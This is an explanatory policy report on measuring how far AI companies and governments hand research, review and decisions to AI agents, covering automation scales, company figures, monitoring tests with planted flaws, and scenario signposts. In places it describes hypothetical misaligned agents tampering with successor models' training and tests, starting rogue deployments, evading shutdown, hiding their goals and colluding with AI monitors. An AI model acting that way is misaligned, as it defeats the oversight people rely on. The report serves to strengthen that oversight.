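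Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, 2026) takes a middle position. In an emergency, AI systems would manage the risks from AI, which includes developing their successors and deciding strategy. Humans would still make longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth, and the systems would remain open to human correction. The paper favours handing off to AI only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. It warns of a bias towards postponing the handoff while still building more powerful AI, which could mean handing off to a more dangerous system.

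Redwood Research regards a rushed handoff as hugely risky and would much rather have more time. The division of labour could also be hard to maintain, because strategy involves values. An AI deciding whether to slow down and let a rival country catch up would be weighing the danger of an accident against the danger of foreign domination, and voters might reasonably expect to make that choice themselves.

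### A narrower definition for AI companies

Pistillo and Mengesha's team at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, avoids most of these disputes by looking only at research and development inside leading AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues define handoff as the process by which a company delegates all the functions of AI research to its own AI agents. It has three components:

- Work execution covers tasks such as writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the signals that reward a model during training.
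- Review means checking what the agents do, both for harmful behaviour and for the quality of their plans and results. A company hands it off when other AI agents do the checking.
- Decision-making includes setting the direction of research and authorising steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

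Handoff is complete when agents are able and authorized to do all of this and develop their successors without any human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues judge that decision-making has shifted least from humans to agents so far.

If agents write the code for a new model and other agents check it, but the chief executive still approves its release, the company has not completed a handoff in Apollo's sense. It may well have handed off trust in Kokotajlo's sense, because a misaligned agent could tamper with the new model's training and with the tests meant to reveal it. Apollo's report warns that each generation of AI could pass its misalignment on to a more capable one in this way. The chief executive's approval would offer little protection if it relied on those tests.

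Apollo's definition is easier to apply, because an inspector can ask who wrote the code, who checked it and who approved the release without first working out whether the AI could take over the world. But it covers only AI companies, so a defence ministry that acted on every recommendation from its AI would not meet it.

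## How can handoffs be measured, and how far have they gone?

AI companies have the best data on handoffs because their agents leave a record of nearly everything they do. By Anthropic's own count, AI now does large parts of almost all the company's research work and leads about a quarter of it, though people still make the biggest decisions. Evidence from the rest of society is scarcer and mostly covers how people use AI, which is a poor measure of how far they trust it or let it decide.

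### The automation scale

Forecasters have mostly judged how close AI is to doing AI research by things that are easy to count, such as computing power or the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Neither shows whether AI could coordinate five projects at once when nobody has defined success. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the research tasks themselves. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but it describes AI research too vaguely to help. For example, one task it lists for computer researchers is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

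In their proposal, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho listed more than 60 tasks, from choosing the next experiment to watching over a training run, in six categories. They rated how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic and Apollo Research have adopted the scale and write the levels as AL0 to AL5. The definitions in this table are Epoch AI's, and the examples are invented.

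| Level | AI's part in the task | Example: a training run fails |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault |
| AL1 | Marginal: occasionally convenient, but the work stays the same | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs, and the engineer diagnoses the fault |
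| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | The engineer suggests three causes, and AI tests each one |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to fix the run, then approves the repair |
| AL5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | AI notices the failure, repairs it and restarts the run |

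Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective", and the list of tasks could go out of date. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their results, but AI agents may share results in other ways. A company could then automate everything that mattered even though AI had not taken over some tasks on the list.

Moving from AL4 to AL5 depends on permission as well as ability. An AI that could work alone stays at AL4 as long as the company insists on approving what it does.

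### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September 2026, it published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

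The research figure comes from an index that uses the automation scale. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built it. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 542 branches. Its model Claude studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

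Pistillo and colleagues collected the results, along with a figure from OpenAI. The earlier number for code comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

| Measure | Reading |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic's AI research in which AI at least collaborates | Over 90% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude does autonomously | None that the company measured in August 2026 |
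| Anthropic's new code that Claude writes | 80% in June 2026, over 90% in November |
| Agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | About 30,000 in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's agent workdays for each human workday in research | 5.7 in November 2026 |

Agents have probably taken over a great many small decisions, such as what to try when an experiment fails. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the 26 per cent as a sign that agents are also taking over important decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to release a model. The evidence doesn't show this. At AL4 a person still supervises and approves the work, and the same report accepts that people set the overall direction and keep the final say on consequential steps.

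Claude has become better at judging what to do next in research. The Next Web describes a test in which Claude picked the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

A weakness of the index is that Claude rates its own work, and outsiders can't tell whether the ratings are fair. People could rate a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks themselves and see how often they agree with Claude. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, and to let them monitor these measurements.

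OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list of tasks to report how often its agents succeed, but it has not published automation levels, which show what staff let agents do. The two companies' figures are therefore hard to compare, because a success rate shows only what agents can do.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's curve, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the curve could flatten, because the tasks that AI does not yet lead are presumably the hardest for it. It could also flatten if managers decide to keep approving the work. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

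### How the figures can mislead

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest of these measures to understand, but probably the least useful from now on. Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 lines a day and its agents write 9,000, so the agents' share is 90 per cent. If the agents' output then grows tenfold, their share rises only to 98.9 per cent. A ministry watching this number would conclude that little had changed. It would also miss when the company started letting agents choose what to build, because the agents were already writing the code.

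Agent workdays have no such ceiling, but they can rise without any further handoff. If a company has ten agents spend a day on the same problem and keeps the best answer, it uses ten agent workdays, but its staff give up no more control than if they had used one agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. After a few projects on this scale, the ratio of agent work to human work mostly reflects how much computing power a company has.

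More code also does not mean proportionally more research. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled the relationship, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In the simplest case, researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. Any code beyond that would add little.

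How long agents wait for people may be a better clue to handoff. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. At that rate, a ten-hour job would involve two hours of work and eight of waiting. Doubling the agent's speed would save one hour, but halving the waiting would save four. As agents get faster, a company gains more by letting them proceed without asking. If waiting time fell sharply, a regulator could ask whether staff were answering faster or agents were asking less.

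Averages can also hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose two companies each have ten lines of research with ten tasks per line, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks at both. At the first company, AI leads two or three tasks in every line, so nothing gets finished unless people do much of the work. At the second, AI leads all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks scattered among the other eight.

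Both companies would report 26 per cent, but the second has two lines of work in which agents come up with an idea, test it and build the result while people only supervise. If one of those lines improves the methods for training new models, AI is already improving AI at that company, which the average doesn't show. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a level for each category of task and to flag any line that AI leads from start to finish. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended that the law require companies to report automation levels.

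An average also depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. If AI leads two tasks out of ten, its share is 20 per cent. Splitting one of those two into three smaller tasks raises the share to four out of twelve, or 33 per cent, although nobody has handed over anything new. Ranking companies would require them all to use the same fixed list of tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Before companies measured automation in this way, they relied partly on asking staff how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

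METR later obtained much better evidence. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team studied Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing and training, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The team ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup.

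The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). What used to be a year's progress would take between eight and nine months at 1.4 times the earlier pace, and about four months at 2.9 times.

METR's most important finding on handoff, as Globaia summarises it, is that AI speeds up research mostly by helping researchers. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers see "signs of life". Research can therefore go twice as fast while people still make most of the important decisions. A company could also put agents in charge of a project and find that they slowed it down. A government that wants to track both speed and handoff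 therefore has to measure them separately.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Pistillo and colleagues add that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped midway through the project. IT之家 reports that Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training does, so a small share in the company's published figures need not mean a small effort.

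People also disagree about whether Anthropic has reached a threshold in its own safety policy. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is, plausibly because of AI, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach this point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Both positions are defensible because the plausible range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, includes the threshold of two.

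### Apollo's measures of decision handoff

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a common standard for what companies disclose. They propose measures that focus mostly on review and decisions, because agents already do so much of the other work.

One suggested way to measure review is to plant harmless flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. The second measure is the time between an agent's action and when somebody has dealt with any problem it caused. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

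These tests matter because people see so little of what agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Human safety reviewers read about 50 a week. At that rate, they would need almost two years to review 5,000 serious flags from a single incident, though the company would surely assign more people. These figures cover only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Staff also see agents' output in their ordinary work.

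To measure how far decisions have been handed off, Pistillo and colleagues would first ask how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone. An agent that only makes existing software run faster cannot do much with its freedom, but one that can start its own training experiments could pursue a line of research that nobody chose. Companies should add up the computing power available to a group of agents if those agents can coordinate. If each of 30,000 agents could use a thousandth of one per cent of a company's computing power, together they would control 30 per cent of it.

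Each company would also list the decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to shut agents down. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but has not said which. Epoch AI's list of tasks covers research decisions, such as whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but omits decisions about safety, so it does not settle which decisions to reserve. Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies disclose every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

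Reserving a decision for a person means little if that person approves whatever the agents propose. The last measure therefore tests the approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they reject. This is the most direct test of decision handoff proposed for AI companies so far, because it would reveal approvers who sign off without checking.

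The rejection rate could still mislead on its own. Suppose a committee considers 100 proposals, ten of them flawed, and rejects eight of the flawed ones and 60 of the 90 sound ones. It is rejecting most of what it sees and can barely tell good from bad, though the first figure alone would make it look vigilant. A company should publish the rejection rates for both flawed and sound proposals.

Testers can also plant only flaws they understand, and approvers may pay more attention when they know they are being tested. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that people could catch a subtle mistake in a research strategy from an AI more capable than they are, while a bad score would be much stronger evidence that they could not.

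### Handoff outside AI companies

Millions of people now ask AI what to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often this undermines their judgement. The researchers used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude without showing anyone the raw text. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Distorted beliefs were the most common of these problems, but fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to cause them. The rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

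Some of the findings look very much like a decision handoff. Users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote complete messages, emojis included, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Many users appeared to send the messages more or less as written. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

The study mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did after the chat. Sharma and colleagues also do not treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself. A person who relies on Claude to choose a train route has handed off a decision without losing anything they care about, so the results cannot be used to count handoffs.

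They also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend is based on conversations that users chose to give feedback on, so the increase may reflect a change in who gives feedback. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If those ratings reflect what people want, a company or a government will not be able to tell from customer satisfaction that people are deferring too much.

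For firms, the most relevant figures come from AI companies' usage data. Anthropic separates "augmentation", in which a person works through a task with Claude, from "automation", which The Decoder describes as delegating the whole task with little back-and-forth. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that augmentation had grown to just over half of conversations on its consumer site. Automation still made up most of the traffic through its programming interface, which lets other software use Claude directly. Anthropic says this traffic comes mostly from businesses, so firms appear to delegate whole tasks more readily than individuals do.

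But the way people use AI is a poor guide to how much is at stake. A firm that has Claude sort 10,000 invoices overnight counts as heavily automated, even if the worst likely result is some late payments. A chief executive who spends an hour discussing with Claude whether to buy a rival counts as augmented. If the executive then follows Claude's advice, that is by far the larger decision handoff.

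AI use is also moving beyond chat, and by June 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI. Coding is the clearest example. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people held with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. It noted that the share of projects on the software-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The value of the typical task, judged by what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by about 25 per cent over the seven months, so people were giving agents bigger jobs as well as using them more.

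Total usage is an even weaker guide to handoff in government, where a few decisions matter far more than the rest. Sharma and colleagues mention that some members of the House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but a politician who does this can still decide how to vote. A ministry could learn more by adapting Apollo's test. If AI recommended which applicants to admit to a retraining scheme, the ministry could record how often officials changed its recommendations, and plant a few errors to see whether they noticed. If officials changed almost nothing and missed most of the errors, the AI would be making the decisions.

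### Trust handoff

None of these figures measures trust handoff, which depends on what AI systems could do if they turned against the people using them. An automation index would give the same score to two agents working at AL4, even if one designs an office dashboard and the other writes the code that trains the next model. A company could have handed off a good deal of trust even at AL2, if AI wrote only a small part of its security software but nobody at the company could check that part.

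For now, the best evidence is expert judgement. Pistillo and colleagues quote a May 2026 report in which METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments (AI systems running without the company's permission). In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). These judgements suggest that by mid-2026 AI companies had handed off some trust, but not yet enough for a betrayal to be catastrophic.

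Turning that judgement into a regular measurement would require estimating how much harm the agents could do with their access and how likely people would be to stop them. Planted flaws help with the second estimate, but only for the kinds of problem testers think to plant. Measuring whether the trust is deserved is even harder. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

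The published figures also leave out how easily a company could take back the work it has handed to agents. A company could test this by having one team work without agents for a week every few months and recording which jobs the team could no longer do.

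## How can handoffs be built into a scenario report?

An official who has read five scenarios still needs a way to tell which one is happening. The Government Office for Science suggests that users ask how they would know they were moving towards one of its futures, and what they would need to measure, but it leaves the choice of measures to them. Handoff is a strong candidate for measurement because the five British scenarios differ widely in how much control people keep over AI, and people could give up much of that control before growth or unemployment figures showed anything unusual.

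### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is an observable measure whose value suggests which scenario the world is moving towards. A trigger is a preset level of that measure at which somebody reviews a plan or acts. In *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), Walker, Rahman and Cave advised governments facing deep uncertainty to start with a limited policy, list the assumptions it depends on, and choose signposts that would show those assumptions failing. When a signpost reaches its trigger, the government corrects the policy, defends it, takes advantage of an unexpected opportunity or, if too many assumptions have failed, starts again.

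British flood planners work this way on the River Thames. They track sea level, among other things, and can bring forward decisions about new defences if the water rises faster than they expected. They can do this without a correct forecast for 2100, as long as they notice the rise early enough to build a barrier.

A trigger for AI also has to come well before the level that people want to avoid. Suppose the share of a company's research that AI leads is rising by 4 percentage points a month, and a government needs nine months to pass and enforce a new rule. The share will rise by 36 points in that time. If the government wants the rule in force before AI leads 80 per cent of the research, it has to start work by the time the share reaches 44 per cent.

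In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for AI. One is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. If either happened, officials would need to revise the assumptions behind any scenario in which advanced AI is still a long way off.

The 50 per cent trigger is a good choice of subject, but nobody could apply it as written because "substantially" has several possible meanings. By its own August 2026 figures, Anthropic had already passed the trigger if AI only has to collaborate (AL3), was about halfway there, at 26 per cent, if AI has to lead (AL4), and had not begun if AI has to work autonomously (AL5). If the share that AI leads kept rising at that rate, it would pass 50 per cent in early 2027. A usable trigger therefore has to specify the automation level,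 the companies it covers and the source of the figure.

Even clearly crossing the threshold would not prove that AI progress was speeding up. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. A report that uses this trigger should pair it with a separate measure of how fast AI is improving.

They also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about what it means once AI has crossed it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. This warning is in slight tension with their own advice to set explicit triggers. The two are compatible if a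 trigger requires particular people to meet and make a decision by a certain date, but leaves the decision to them.

### Question clusters

A signpost shows only what has already happened, but forecasting whether it will appear can give earlier warning. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes combining scenarios with forecasting. Planners write the scenarios, then attach clusters of short-term questions whose answers would be early signs of one future or another. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer and revise their estimates as news arrives.

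For a future in which people approve whatever AI proposes, a cluster might ask whether these things will happen by the end of 2027:

- A leading AI company reports that AI leads more than half of its research.
- A leading AI company lets agents start a large training run without a person's approval.
- A British government department lets AI settle benefit claims that no official has looked at.
- In a government test, officials reject fewer than half of the flawed AI recommendations that testers have planted.

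Any one of these could happen for an unrelated reason. A company might pass 50 per cent because it changed its list of tasks, and a department might automate claims to clear a backlog. If forecasters raised their probabilities for all four within a few months, planners would have a much better reason to take that future seriously, even before any of them had happened.

The questions also need answers that differ between scenarios. It would be easy to settle whether AI writes 95 per cent of a leading company's new code, but the answer would be little help in choosing between the British futures, because AI writes nearly all code even in the two slowest.

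Short-term questions also show which forecasters to trust. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. The superforecasters were furthest off, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when the AI experts had improved. Low probabilities in a cluster should therefore give a government little reassurance. But handoff also depends on what managers and ministers allow, so forecasters who have learned to expect rapid technical progress could overestimate the probability of handoff.

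### Whose handoff, and which kind?

To build a handoff indicator, report writers first have to choose whose handoffs to measure, and whether to measure handoffs of trust or of decisions. "AI is taking over" could mean that agents choose a company's experiments, that officials approve benefit decisions without reading them, or that an army cannot operate without software it is unable to check. A single index of all three would be hard to interpret, since a rise could come from any of them.

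A national report probably needs at least two indicators. One would cover decision handoff in government departments. Ministers are directly responsible for these departments and can order tests of how many planted flaws officials reject, similar to the tests Apollo Research has proposed for AI companies. The other indicator would cover AI companies, because agents that design their own successors could become dangerous even while every government department was still carefully checking its AI's advice.

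The next step is to set a baseline. Anthropic's August 2026 figures are a start for AI companies, though other companies have not published comparable ones. Departments would have to run a first round of tests before the report came out so that readers could tell whether later results were better or worse.

The Government Office for Science also describes a possible baseline for what people permit AI to do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools, and graded how much autonomy each one gives the AI on a five-level scale. In finance, it found a growing number of new interfaces between December 2024 and July 2025 that let AI take consequential actions, such as transferring assets or trading, rather than only read and analyse data. The grades measure what developers have made possible,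 not how many firms use the interfaces or whether a person approves each transfer.

### Human control in the British scenarios

The writers then give the indicator a level and a date in each scenario. The British scenarios have plenty of material for this but few numbers. In the table below, the human control column comes from the scenarios, and the handoff column is an interpretation of it. The percentages are invented examples of the share of planted flaws that officials might reject.

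| Scenario | Human control by 2030 | Large-scale handoff | Flawed advice rejected in 2028 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Organisations often limit AI's access and autonomy. Workers manage several agents and check on them periodically | Little of either kind | 85%, then 85% |
| Open Frontier | Workers check on agents as in Slow Burn, but organisations often give AI significant access and autonomy. Operators occasionally lose control of it | Some trust, few decisions | 85%, then 80% |
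| Augmented Growth | People review output, set strategy and limit what agents can do, but many workers cannot do their jobs without AI | Some trust, few decisions | 65%, then 60% |
| Transformation Economy | Agents carry out whole projects. People give final approval to strategic decisions but overrule AI less and less | Much trust, and a growing share of decisions | 55%, then 35% |
| Take-Off | People nominally approve strategic decisions, but almost always rubber-stamp advice they struggle to understand. AI controls critical systems | Both | 40%, then 10% |

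The scenarios' existing scores cannot show handoffs, because the office treats AI's autonomy as one part of adoption, along with how many people and firms use AI. Augmented Growth and Take-Off therefore both score 4 for adoption, although people check most of the AI's work in Augmented Growth and approve almost anything in Take-Off.

A measure of capability would not be enough either. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from the same technology, so an official who watched only what AI could do would not be able to tell them apart. Their rejection rates, however, differ by 25 points in 2030.

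The rejection rate is much less useful for distinguishing Slow Burn from Open Frontier, because the two scenarios describe ordinary office work in almost the same words. They differ in trust, since only Open Frontier has rogue systems that evade shutdown. To tell them apart, a report would need a signpost such as the number of systems that their operators could not switch off.

Putting numbers on the scenarios makes the writers commit to specific claims. In Augmented Growth, people stay in the loop for most tasks, but relying on AI weakens many workers' skills. Whoever fills in the table has to decide whether these workers would still notice a bad recommendation. The invented figure of 60 per cent is based on the assumption that many would not. Readers who disagree can dispute that figure more easily than a phrase like "in the loop".

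The earlier date also matters because the decisive advances in AI come from 2029 onwards in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A signpost with values only for 2030 might give a year's warning or less. The British scenarios concentrate on 2030, so the writers would have to work out for themselves how control changes before then.

### Marking handoffs on the branches

Kokotajlo intended the terms "trust handoff" and "decision handoff" partly as labels for a diagram of a scenario's branches. "Trust handoff" marks the date by which some group of AI systems could plausibly take over the world if it tried. "Decision handoff" marks the date by which AI systems are in practice steering society. Between the two dates, people still give the orders but depend on the AI's goodwill.

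On a diagram of *AI 2027*, the trust label would go at September 2027, around the time the story splits. The decision label would come at least several months later in the race ending, and by July 2028 in the slowdown ending. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down before that, so the diagram would also need a third label for trust that people have taken back. Without it, readers could not see that the two endings differ in whether the first handoff was reversible.

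*AI 2040* uses the idea less. Its introduction does not mention handoff, though the AI Futures Project warns there that people will not keep "effective control" of superintelligent AI if the race continues. The term does appear in the supplement on alignment. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the supplement divides a responsible company's path into four phases: preparing, using increasingly capable AI to speed up safety research, pausing, and finally letting AI manage its own further development.

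The pause begins at "Min-H", the threshold where AI first becomes capable enough that it could take over this management if it were trustworthy. During the pause, the company uses most of its lead over competitors to work on making the AI trustworthy. Another threshold, "Max-C", is the highest capability at which methods for controlling AI still work.

These thresholds describe what AI can do, while Kokotajlo's labels describe what people have let it do. A company could reach Min-H and still make every decision itself. If it kept using AI beyond Max-C, it would be relying on the AI not to resist, which comes close to a trust handoff even if no one chose to make one. A diagram with both thresholds and labels could show how long people waited after a handoff became possible, or how far they went past the point where they could still prevent one.

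The supplement's "handoff point" also combines the two kinds of handoff, since AI then both builds its own successors and makes the strategic decisions. Responsibility could shift gradually rather than at a single point.

All this applies to Plan C, in which one company has a lead of a year or less. For Plan A, the clearest statement about handoff is in the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post. One of the scenario's authors explained there that the epilogue gives concrete answers to long-run questions because the team did not want to stop at "handoff to the AIs", but thought that in practice people should mostly be handing off to AI by then. Someone who reads only the epilogue could easily mistake its answers for human choices, and a decision label at 2040 would prevent this.

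The trust label is harder to place in Plan A, which relies on AI systems to watch one another from 2035. If the watchers could collude with the systems they watch, people have already handed off trust by then. If they could not, the label might belong at 2040. The writers would have to decide which they believed, or put a question mark on the diagram. Either would be more informative to an official than leaving the issue out.

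### A trigger, an action and an owner

Each signpost then needs a trigger, an action to take when the signpost reaches that trigger, and a person or body responsible for the action. This table is an invented example using British institutions.

| Signpost | Trigger | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that AI leads at any leading company | More than 50 per cent | Within 30 days, review every major plan that assumes slow AI progress | Government Office for Science |
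| Decisions that a company reserves for people | An agent makes one without approval | Inspect the company, and prepare to restrict the agents' access | AI Security Institute |
| Flawed recommendations that officials reject | Below 60 per cent in a department for two quarters running | Stop using AI for the department's most serious decisions until officials pass a new test | The department's most senior official |

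The owner is easy to leave out, but the plan is unlikely to work without one. Sarma and colleagues note that governments rarely start basing plans on forecasts unless somebody senior directs them to. The owner also needs to have the right powers beforehand. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter the company, and if the government waited for the trigger before asking Parliament for that right, it would probably be too late.

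When to act depends on the kind of handoff. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on what AI has shown it can do, without waiting for people to use it widely, and to base labour policies on visible effects such as job losses. By the same reasoning, a trigger for trust handoff should depend on what AI systems could do with their access, even if they have behaved perfectly. A trigger for decision handoff can depend on how people behave, because officials who have stopped checking can start again. Responses that take years to prepare are an exception, because a government that waits for mass unemployment before designing income support will leave people without help in the meantime.

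For the most serious cases, Pistillo and colleagues mention stronger responses that others have proposed, including protocols for containing AI, emergency orders, and slowing AI development. A report could reserve these for a higher trigger, such as evidence that a company's AI agents were approving the release of their own successors.

The highest trigger should come well before complete handoff, because the last steps could go quickly. As agents get faster, waiting for people takes up more of each project, so a company gains more from every approval it removes. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect to complete the process in 2027 or 2028, before AI outperforms experts in the British scenarios. The companies may be too optimistic, but a trigger that a government expects to need in 2029 should already work in 2027.

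### Updating the odds

A signpost can also change a scenario's probability. Suppose, for now, that exactly one of the five British scenarios will come true and that an official initially gives each a 20 per cent chance. The signpost is that officials reject fewer than 60 per cent of the planted flaws in 2028. The official judges that the chance of seeing this is 0.1 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, 0.4 in Augmented Growth, 0.6 in Transformation Economy and 0.9 in Take-Off.

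To update, the official multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the chance of the signpost in that scenario, then divides each product by the sum of all five. For Take-Off, the product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The five products add up to 0.42, so Take-Off's updated probability is 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 43 per cent.

| Scenario | Chance of the signpost | Starting probability | If the signpost appears | If it does not |
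|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 0.1 | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Open Frontier | 0.1 | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| Augmented Growth | 0.4 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Transformation Economy | 0.6 | 20% | 29% | 14% |
| Take-Off | 0.9 | 20% | 43% | 3% |

(Rounding makes one column add up to slightly more than 100.)

Take-Off has more than doubled in probability, but it is still less likely than not. The signpost has mostly ruled out the two slow scenarios. It does much less to distinguish Take-Off from Transformation Economy, because officials might well stop checking AI's advice in both. If the signpost does not appear, the probability of Take-Off falls to 3 per cent.

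A signpost for trust handoff could help to separate the last two scenarios. One option is that AI runs the security of critical systems and no person can check its work. This would be a better signpost than a count of visible AI incidents, which might look reassuring in Take-Off, the most dangerous future, because the leading system hides its goals so well that incidents look isolated and every fix seems to work. If the chance of seeing this signpost is 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in the five scenarios, then seeing it as well as the first signpost would raise the probability of Take-Off from 43 to 67 per cent, and not seeing it would lower that probability to 17 per cent. This assumes that, within any one scenario, neither signpost makes the other more likely. If a single new model had persuaded both officials and security staff to stop checking, the second signpost would add much less information.

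The result also depends on the official's starting probabilities and on which futures are listed. An official who first gave Take-Off 5 per cent, and divided the rest equally among the other four futures, would raise it to only 14 per cent after the first signpost. If "none of these" were added as a sixth equally likely future, with a 0.5 chance of producing the signpost, Take-Off would reach 35 per cent instead of 43.

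But the calculation works only if no two scenarios can come true together, and the British scenarios can overlap. If the real future mixed elements of several, as the office expects, the 43 per cent would be meaningless.

The solution is to update the answer to one question instead of the whole story. The writers could divide rejection rates for 2030 into three bands, such as 60 per cent or more, 30 to just under 60 per cent, and below 30 per cent. The actual rate will fall in exactly one band. The official can update the probability of each band, then use Take-Off to think about what life in the lowest one might be like.

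The office could adopt this method and still decline to say how likely each band is. It would publish only how likely each signpost is in each band, and readers would supply their own starting probabilities. A sceptic and an enthusiast could then start with different probabilities and still agree in advance on which evidence should change them, and by how much.

### How the indicator can fail

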